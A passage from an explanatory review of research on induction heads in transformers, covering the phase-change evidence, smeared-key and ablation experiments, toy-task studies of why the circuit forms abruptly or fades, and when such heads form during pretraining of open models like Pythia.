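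A training schedule can also cause abrupt changes. The researchers reduced weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change in the small models. But they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the range they give for the phase change in those models. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, since one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change. The change also occurred in small models trained only on books. But models trained on the same dataset all saw the same examples in the same order, so their similar timing is weaker evidence than it would be with independently shuffled data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still describes when and why these heads form on natural text as unclear.

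The mechanism behind the score may still change after the phase change, even though the score stays constant. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall, so a further reduction of 0.4 nats probably becomes harder and may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

Later evidence supports this caution. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked heads that favor a copied answer in OLMo-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. Their direct contribution peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and was below 0.10 by 336 billion. Ablating such heads had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion, so they were still working.

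### Building the previous-token step into attention

In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the keys lack the information about preceding tokens that induction needs. Olsson and colleagues supplied it by letting each head mix the keys of neighboring tokens. In these "smeared key" models, head $h$ replaces its key at position $j$ with

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h.$$

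Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The head works as usual when the weight is 1, but when it is 0, the key at each position carries information about the previous token, which a previous-token head would otherwise supply. The first token of a text keeps its own key. The values don't change, so a head that attends to B can still copy B.

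Consider the sequence S A B C A, where S is a start token, and suppose again that a full match scores 8. With a weight of 0.1, the key at B is nine tenths A and scores 7.2, while the two A positions score 0.8 each, so B receives 99.5% of the attention. With a weight of 0.5, B and both A positions all score 4, and B receives only 33%. Smearing alone doesn't create an induction head, because the head must still learn a suitable weight, a query that matches A, and an OV circuit that copies.

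If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should undergo the phase change, and deeper ones might undergo it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, the one-layer model acquired in-context learning, and the two-layer model acquired it earlier than its control.

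Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that point in training but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. A model could acquire an ability in one way and later depend on a different component for it. Smearing the keys provides evidence of causation because it changes when the circuit can form, and the ability shifts with it. The result also weakens the explanation that models are simply learning to combine layers, since a one-layer model has no second layer to combine with.

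But the change isn't specific to induction. A head whose keys include information about the preceding token could also learn fixed rules about word pairs, such as that "York" after "New" makes "Manhattan" more likely later on. These rules would improve prediction from context without any copying. A more selective experiment would give the model the same keys but somehow prevent it from using them for induction.

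Research on newer architectures shows that this shortcut is useful but that its effect is hard to isolate. *Test-time regression* (2025) shows that a single layer can recall what followed an earlier token if its keys come from the preceding token. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) mixes neighboring values as well as keys to make induction easier to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced Canon layers, which mix information from about four neighboring tokens. On a recall task with sequences of length 500, an ordinary one-layer transformer needed a width of 128, but one with Canon layers needed 16, the same as a two-layer model.

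Yet its sequel, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), attributes most of the gain from Canon layers to their effect in later layers, where they help models learn multi-step tasks. So an improvement after adding local mixing doesn't have to come from induction, at least in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and they consider the experiment weak evidence about large models.

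### Ablating heads in the small models

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. For each ablation, Olsson and colleagues set the head's output to zero but kept all attention patterns as they were in a normal run. Later heads attended to the same positions as before but no longer received the ablated head's output from them.

Ablating heads while keeping attention patterns frozen makes previous-token heads look less important than they are. Their main role in the circuit is to determine where the induction head attends, and the frozen patterns preserve that effect. The ablations measure what each head contributes through its output, not whether the circuit would work without it.

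In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is fairly easy to interpret in these models because, with attention patterns frozen, the logits are essentially a sum of contributions from the heads and from the current token. The current token's contribution is the same whatever came before it, so any benefit from earlier context must come from the heads.

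Ablating most other heads improved the in-context learning score, but a better score doesn't always mean that a model uses context better. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 at the 50th token but by only 0.2 at the 500th, because copying from context makes up for some of the damage there. The score then improves from −0.4 to −0.5, although the model has become worse at both positions.

Olsson and colleagues also compared the effect of each ablation with the phase change. Ablating an induction head shifted the losses on individual tokens back toward their values before the change, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that is not an induction head had a similar effect late in training, which they could not explain.

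In models with MLPs, the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. Ablating a head may disrupt neurons in a later MLP even if the head contributes nothing useful to in-context learning, which would exaggerate its importance. Or an MLP may receive similar information from two heads and work nearly as well with one, which would make both look unimportant. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects were also much less concentrated in a few heads, and in the six-layer model, ablating one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from the others. Olsson and colleagues call the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the primary mechanism in these models.

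*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in eight small open models and compared the effect on a copying task with that of ablating 24 random heads. Ablating the induction head hurt copying significantly more in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, ablating an MLP did more damage than ablating the head. Ablating one head leaves intact any others that do the same job, so the weak results don't show that copying works without induction heads.

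Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much compute, so there is no direct test of the hypothesis in the models it is mainly about. A larger model has more heads to test, and each test takes longer, so the total compute grows with about the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters. A full set of ablations takes about 10,000 times as much compute for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 13 million.

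### Extending the case to large models

The fourth argument is based on three induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that also do more abstract work, including the translation and classification heads described earlier. So few selected examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way, and Olsson and colleagues claim only that they make a larger role for induction heads plausible.

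Later research suggests that abstract tasks such as translation may often depend on different heads from the ones that best repeat random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The concept heads are responsible for translating words, while the token heads are essential for repeating nonsense. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

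Olsson and colleagues base their fifth argument on how induction heads work. The more text an induction head can search, the more matches it can find, so it should make later tokens easier to predict. This is a good reason to expect some contribution in any model that has induction heads, but it doesn't show how large the contribution is. In the two-layer attention-only model, the only apparent alternative explanation was simple copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and show no comparable improvement.

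Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the mechanism in other two-layer attention-only models and published the results as a comment on the paper. He replaced a head's attention pattern with an ideal one and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this reversed. For a previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99%. For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. These rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

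The sixth argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both form induction heads and undergo the phase change, and they have similar in-context learning scores before and after it. If the mechanism were different in large models, one might expect the measurements to show it. But large models have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other multi-head mechanisms may form in the same period of training and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

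Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models. Many later layers in the larger models can therefore process the heads' output or add other mechanisms, so the small models are a less reliable guide to how the large ones use context.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

If the phase change consists mainly of learning to copy, it should disappear when training doesn't reward copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this with a one-billion-parameter model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same text. The model still received these tokens as input but wasn't directly trained to predict them. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

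By the end of training, the model with less reason to copy was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens than a model trained in the usual way. Only one of its heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and that head's score rose gradually. A separate control run excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the one with less reason to copy. Having fewer training targets therefore does not by itself explain the drop in copying.

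The ordinary model's in-context learning score improved suddenly, as in the 2022 study, while the score of the model whose training rewarded copying less got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the scores using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models' scores no longer differed significantly. This supports the idea that learning to copy causes the sudden improvement, but it also means we can infer little from that improvement about other uses of context.

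Few-shot accuracy changed much less. The researchers gave both models five solved examples of each of 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the model with less reason to copy and 20.6% for the ordinary one. When the researchers excluded cases where the right answer happened to appear among the examples, the model with less reason to copy did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

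The hypothesis therefore holds up better for the loss-based score than for in-context learning more broadly. Models can learn to solve few-shot tasks without the phase change, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that the heads that represent the task are mostly different from induction heads. But the experiment by Şahin and colleagues reduced copying without eliminating it, and accuracy on some tasks was low in both models, averaging only 4–6% for translation. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends, but the largest models remain untested.

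## Why formation is abrupt: experiments on small controlled transformers

A language model learns thousands of regularities at once, which makes it hard to tell why its induction heads appear suddenly. Several groups have therefore trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks for which an induction head is the best solution, or one of only a few good ones. These models are small enough to retrain many times, changing one part of the circuit each time.

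### Learning labels from examples

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained models on sequences of items and labels. Each item is a vector of random numbers and belongs to a class. The model sees several item-label pairs, then one more item, the query, whose label it must predict. It can either memorize the label of each class or copy the label from a matching example, as Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Induction Heads*. Reddy found that induction heads formed suddenly, and described them with a simplified three-parameter model. The analysis tracked internal measurements during training, which can show that changes happen together, but not which of them causes the jump.

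In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a task that a model cannot solve by memorizing labels. Each sequence shows images of two different handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query that matches one of the characters. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can find the right one only in the context. The paper measures few-shot accuracy, but on a task that copying can solve.

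With 50 characters and five labels, accuracy first rose to about 50% and stayed there. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned to guess one of the two labels in the sequence but had not learned which one belonged to the query. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, just as heads in the second layer began to attend to the right label. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels that were absent from its training data.

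All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues ablated any one of them, accuracy barely changed, falling by only about one percentage point even without the strongest head. When they ablated all the others, the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy. The heads' contributions add up, and the weaker ones together can replace the strongest, so a head that performs well alone can look unimportant when it is the only one ablated.

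The spare heads mainly speed up learning. Models trained with a single active head in the second layer still solved the task, but the jump came later. Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues investigated the cause of the jump with a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they fix chosen activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest of the model learn as usual. If the loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, the cause must be at least partly in what the model still has to learn. They applied this method to a model with only the strongest induction head active in its second layer.

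| Supplied from the start | Still to be learned | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token and copying of it | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
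| First layer and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact. One, in the first layer, records the previous token. The second matches the query to that record, and the third copies the label to the output. The matching and copying subcircuits each develop without a clear jump when the other two subcircuits are already in place.

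A small calculation shows why learning them together is different. Singh and colleagues use a toy model with three vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the subcircuits and $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ the loss, which is zero when all three equal 1. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three start at 0.1, $bc$ is only 0.01 and $a$ barely moves. They take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and by then the loss has fallen by less than a quarter. They reach 0.9 only 1.4 units later, when 93% of the loss is gone. If $b$ and $c$ are instead held at 1, $a$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units and moves fastest at the beginning. Each part of the circuit receives little training signal while the other parts are weak, and more as they improve.

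The experiments suggest that copying can be hard to learn. Earlier explanations had mostly considered the first layer and the matching, on the assumption that copying was easy. Copying took much longer to learn when the training data had more labels, while matching did not. More characters slowed only matching. Both changes delayed the jump. Singh and colleagues speculate that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

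Clamping makes the task somewhat easier than an ordinary finished first layer would, because the researchers kept the supplied first-layer output separate from the rest of the residual stream. Normally the two are mixed, so some of the speed-up may come from this separation.

### From 19 parameters to three

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues found the same three parts through mathematical analysis. They studied a simplified transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, and a linear output layer. The model receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, all new random vectors, and must give the label of a query item. If each vector has 64 entries, the model has about 115,000 weights, but they proved that 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, describe all the changes that training makes to these weights.

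The proof relies on symmetry. The items point in random directions, so rotating all of them in the same way changes neither the task nor the average gradient. Only multiples of the identity matrix are unaffected by every rotation, so one number describes a block of weights that compares items with items. Blocks that compare positions need two numbers, because each label's position vector is a fixed transformation of its item's. Blocks that would mix items with positions stay at zero.

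This requires all weights to start at zero and every training step to use the average over all possible data. Real training meets neither condition, but when Muşat and colleagues trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights had the predicted structure.

Three of the 19 pseudo-parameters were much larger than the rest at the end of training:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to its item in the first layer.
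- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the label whose item matches it.
- $\gamma$ passes the retrieved label to the output.

They correspond to the three parameters in Reddy's model, and they divide the circuit much as the clamping experiments do.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the model again with the other 16 pseudo-parameters held at zero. The loss followed nearly the same course, with a plateau and a sudden drop that came slightly earlier. So the interaction of the induction head's three parts was enough to produce the drop. But the items and labels in this task are always new, so the model cannot memorize them. Where memorization is possible, other strategies can affect how the circuit forms.

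The analysis also predicts that formation time grows with $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes formation take about four times as long. The model learns the output step, $\gamma$, first. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which contains the right label in proportion to $1/N$, so passing this average on already reduces the loss. Matching comes next, but the first layer is still averaging, so the position of each label contains only a faint trace of its item. The gradient for $\beta$ is therefore proportional to $1/N^2$. Once matching works, $\alpha$ receives a strong gradient and is learned soon after.

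For this part of the proof, Muşat and colleagues allowed only the three parameters to change and assumed that the query always refers to the last pair. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a comparable measurement from a similar recall task, in which the length of the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power of 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power of 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the plateau 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary size makes it 1.7 times as long.

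### Single counts before pair counts

Each query in these tasks has one right answer, whereas text is less predictable. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) chose a task in which the model can only estimate probabilities. They trained it on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each training sequence had new transition probabilities, usually for two or three states, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

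During training, the models went through three strategies. They first gave every state the same probability, then used the frequency of each state in the sequence, and finally counted which state had followed the current one. Suppose the sequence is

A B A B A A B A B A

and the model must predict the next state. A occurs six times and B four times. But A has been followed by another state five times so far, and in four of those cases it was B. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times state $j$ has followed state $i$, $N_i$ the number of transitions from $i$ and $k$ the number of states, the best estimate is

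$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

The added terms reflect the assumption that, before any data, all transition probabilities are equally plausible.

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Single counts | 4/10 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Pair counts | (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Single counts do worse than uniform guessing here, but they do better on average, so the model learns them.

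Edelman and colleagues call the circuit behind the third strategy a statistical induction head. As in an ordinary induction circuit, the second layer attends from the current A to all five positions that follow an earlier A. Four of these contain B, so equal attention gives B a weight of 0.8, close to the ideal 0.71. In longer sequences, the added terms matter less and the two values converge.

The models relied on single counts for a long time before their loss dropped a second time. To test whether this simpler strategy helps or hinders learning pair counts, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which all states are equally common in the long run, so single counts carry no useful information. These models learned pair counts much faster, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the simpler strategy delays learning of the better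 one.

However, the comparison changes both how useful single counts are and how many probabilities the model must estimate. Two states, A and B, are equally common only if a switch from A to B is as likely as the reverse, which leaves one probability to estimate instead of two. This could also make learning easier.

Training on sequences in which each state depends on the previous two added another stage. The models went from guessing uniformly to using single counts, then pair counts and finally triple counts, with a plateau before each improvement. Models with only one head per layer never got beyond pair counts.

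### How a model leaves the plateau

If all three strengths in the product model start at exactly zero, nothing ever changes. Real models start near zero, and yet they reliably find the induction head. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the reason in a Markov task with ten states. They reduced a two-layer attention-only model to a few parameters, two of which dominate: $\delta$, the strength of attention to the preceding state, and $\beta$, the strength of matching. (This $\beta$ has the same role as Muşat and colleagues' $\beta$, and $\delta$ the same role as their $\alpha$.)

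A rough calculation suggests that neither parameter helps without the other. The loss then depends on the product $\beta\delta$, so making both negative should work as well as making both positive. A more careful calculation for sequences of length $N$ gives each a small push of its own:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

Here $H_N$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. $F_1$ is about 0.08 in this task and arises because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. This tendency makes attention to the preceding state a little useful even before the model can match anything.

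To check this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the push on $\delta$. $\beta$ still grew in proportion to training time, but $\delta$ now depended on $\beta$ and so grew with the square of training time, as predicted. The circuit therefore develops steadily during the plateau. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax turns small further increases into large changes in attention, and the loss falls steeply.

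In all three theoretical accounts, matching develops before attention to the previous token. Edelman and colleagues found this order clearly in a minimal model of the task and less clearly in real transformers. The accounts differ on how long formation takes. For models trained to predict only the last state of a sequence, Gibson and colleagues calculate a formation time that grows as $N/\log N$, much more slowly than the $N^2$ for the labeled-example task. This is probably because a longer Markov sequence contains more matches for the current state, while each additional pair in the labeled-example task adds another distractor.

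### A different circuit in each phase

Minegishi and colleagues trained models on three tasks, each of which assigns its own fixed labels to the same 64 classes. Each sequence contains four examples from one task and a query whose class is not among them, so copying from the context is not enough. The model has to infer which task the examples come from and recall the query's label for that task from its weights.

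Accuracy rose in three steps, and the circuit changed at each one. At 30–40% accuracy, both layers attended mainly to the query, so the model picked one of the three possible labels without using the examples. At about 75%, the first layer also attended to the labels in the context but did not connect them to their items. At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, like a previous-token head, and the second layer attended to the combined pairs.

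In the middle step, labels alone help the model, even though they seem to contain little information without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a simpler version that has two tasks, each of which gives every class a different label. Suppose the query would have label 3 in the first task and label 7 in the second. If 7 appears in the context, it belongs to another class, which rules out the second task, so the answer must be 3. With $K$ classes and four examples, 7 appears with probability $4/(K-1)$. For nine classes that is half the time, which raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. Trained models' accuracy closely matched such predictions.

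With several heads per layer, different heads developed different circuits in parallel, and overall accuracy rose much more smoothly, but the individual circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve in a large model is therefore weak evidence that its circuits form gradually.

### In-context strategies that fade

An induction circuit can also disappear after it forms. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to handwritten characters but gave each of 12,800 classes a fixed label throughout training. The context always contained a character from the same class as the query, so the model could either copy the label from the context or memorize it.

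To distinguish copying from memory, the researchers tested the model on sequences in which the two characters had swapped labels. A model that copies gives the label in the context, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Copying dominated early in training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and after that the model relied on memory.

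The final strategy still needed the context, since accuracy was barely above chance when the right label was absent from the sequence. The model had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it used this knowledge to find and copy that label from the context, regardless of which character the label appeared next to.

The second-layer heads, which had been the induction heads, stayed nearly the same during this change. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier versions of the model the final version's second layer, those versions behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they instead held the first layer fixed from some point on, the model's behavior stopped changing. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. A second-layer head can therefore stop doing induction without a change in its weights,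 because its input has changed.

Singh and colleagues use the word "coopetition" because the strategies compete for control of the output but share the second layer. In this task, copying could not emerge quickly without the slower strategy, which helped build the shared part. By contrast, the induction head in Muşat and colleagues' experiment needed no help, but their model had no fixed labels to memorize. Whether copying fades also depends on the data. It persisted when the query was the same image as the matching example, instead of another drawing of the same character.

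### How data diversity decides which circuit wins

Gibson and colleagues varied how much there was to memorize by training models on sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains, rather than a new chain for every sequence. A model can then use an induction head, which works for any chain, or identify which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use that chain's memorized transition probabilities. The second method needs less context but fails on new chains.

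The recognition circuit works differently from an induction head. The first attention layer and its MLP encode each pair of neighboring states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP turns the average and the current state into a prediction. In an activation-patching test, the researchers replaced the average from one chain's sequence with the average from another chain's sequence. The model then predicted according to the second chain, which is good evidence that the average identifies the chain.

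The outcome depended on $K$:

| Number of training chains | What the model learns after single counts |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorizes the chains and forms no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms an induction head, then gradually switches to memorized chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It forms an induction head and keeps it |

The lower boundary results from a race between memorizing the chains and forming an induction head. Memorization takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Whichever circuit first predicts better gains more influence on the output and receives more of the gradient, which slows the other down. In 64 training runs with 94 chains that differed only in their random seed, some formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 iterations.

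Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the model's learning to attend to the previous state, without changing its design, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction head to form. Giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorization, raised that number about tenfold.

The upper boundary seems to depend on the model's capacity. In a stripped-down version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the boundary by a factor of ten, so the figure of 7,000 is specific to this model. Gibson and colleagues obtained that figure by measuring how long models kept the induction head before memorization overtook it, then extrapolating to the point where this time would become infinite. A second estimate, based on the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000.

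Between the two boundaries, the induction head fades, as it did in Singh and colleagues' character task, but a different layer changes. Here the second layer stops matching while the first continues to record the previous state. In the character task, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same.

With enough training chains and a large enough average vector, the stripped-down recognition circuit also learned to estimate transition probabilities for new chains, although it has no mechanism for matching. Good predictions on new chains therefore do not prove that a model has an induction head.

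### What these tasks leave out

These tasks test only one skill, so the loss plateaus when that skill does. A language model improves at many other things in the meantime, so the change appears as only a small bump in its training curve. It must also distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, compared with ten states or five labels in these tasks. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that both matching and copying would then take longer to learn.

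Text also contains dependencies of many lengths. Gibson and colleagues studied only pairs of neighboring states, but expect deeper models with richer data to go through a series of transitions. With many heads learning in parallel, these transitions could overlap and be hard to detect without looking inside the model.

The formulas for formation time are even harder to transfer. Gibson and colleagues found that their formula holds for plain stochastic gradient descent with one way of encoding positions, but does not capture the effects of more elaborate optimizers and encodings. Muşat and colleagues count context length in pairs, only one of which is relevant. In text, words tend to recur in clusters, so the useful match may be closer and the effective context shorter.

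It is also unclear what in ordinary text would correspond to the number of chains, because a text mixes topics, authors and formats, and both memory and copying can help predict the same passage. The experiments give a reason to expect more induction from more varied data, but they do not show how to calculate how varied the data must be.

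## Formation during the pretraining of open models

Researchers study when induction heads form in real language models by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Few developers publish early ones. The research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each size of its Pythia models, starting with the random weights before training. Xu (2026) notes in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that the first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, comes after 2 billion training tokens, and the first for the related model OLMoE comes after 20 billion. Induction heads may have formed well before these checkpoints.

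### Predicting when formation starts

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences a model processes before each weight update) and the context size (the length of each sequence in tokens). They also used six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted how the highest prefix-matching score among its heads changed during training and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. The end of the first, flat line marks the start of formation.

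Across 35 models, they found that formation starts after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context size. The equation leaves out model size because it made no measurable difference.

For a batch of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, $B^{0.37}$ is about 10.1 and $C^{0.62}$ is about 73.5, so $U$ is about 776 updates. Each update uses 524,288 tokens, so the total is about 407 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but raises the total number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many. Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by 35% and raises the total number of tokens by 30%.

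Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six of the settings three times each, which allows a comparison:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The equation's predictions have the right order of magnitude but are off by more than a third in some cases. It also overstates the benefit of very large batches. It predicts that increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences would reduce the number of updates by 40%, but the actual reduction was only 16%.

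Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. The correlation overstates the fit because both numbers include batch size and context size as factors. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the equation explained 77% to 93% of the variance.

Pythia models use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, for which the equation gives 391 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens. Xu measured Pythia 1B differently, dividing a head's attention to the token that induction should pick out by a baseline for other positions. The head strongest at the end of training was below this baseline after 256 updates and at about four times the baseline after 512. After 1,000 updates, the strongest head in the model was at 125 times the baseline. This agrees with the prediction, although Pythia 1B was also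 one of the models used to fit the equation.

Longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed for induction heads to form in ordinary text, although they delayed formation in the artificial recall tasks because they contained more distractors. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that fewer updates are needed in ordinary text because a longer context also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated token pairs to learn from.

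### How much repetition is enough

Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens formed no induction heads. More than 95% of such short passages contain no repeated token pair, so an induction head would have almost nothing to predict.

Aoyama and colleagues separate two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "ran" instead of "sat", so the reliability is 1/2.

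They trained 60 small models on artificial sequences with different combinations of the two. The sequences followed the pair statistics of real English but had a fixed frequency and reliability in their second half. With frequency $F$ and reliability $R$, the boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}.$$

If half of the tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 0.20 is enough. The required reliability rises to 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats, and to 0.89 if 1% are.

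Reliability matters more than frequency for forming induction heads. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but induction heads formed only in the second case. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies is wrong nine times out of ten, so it helps the model little.

The model still formed induction heads at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, just below the boundary, so the boundary is not sharp. In another experiment, with fully artificial data, only one of nine types of data produced them at this setting. In that type, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors. When each token was independent of the one before, no heads passed the prefix-matching test, even at a frequency and reliability of 0.9.

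The exact numbers probably don't apply to ordinary text. Based on their short-context models, Aoyama and colleagues guess that induction heads in ordinary text need a frequency of 0.1–0.2 and a reliability of 0.1–0.15, which is below the fitted boundary. This may be because every token in the artificial data had the same reliability. In real text, a rare surname may predict its next token very well while "the" predicts almost nothing, so average reliability can be low even when many tokens are worth copying.

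### Tracing a head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual training samples that contribute most to an induction head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measurement of a model would change if one sample had counted slightly more in training. For a sample $z$ and a measurement $f$, the influence is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

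The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in weight space that most increases the loss on the sample, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that most increases the measurement. If they point in opposite directions, training on the sample also increases $f$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Chen and colleagues restricted the calculation to the weights of one head and approximated $H$, which is too large to invert exactly. For $f$, they used how much the head directly raises the logits of the correct tokens in repeated random sequences.

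The most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters.

Influence scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period in which the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, weakened or delayed the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so the influential samples mainly affect how fast the heads form. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others.

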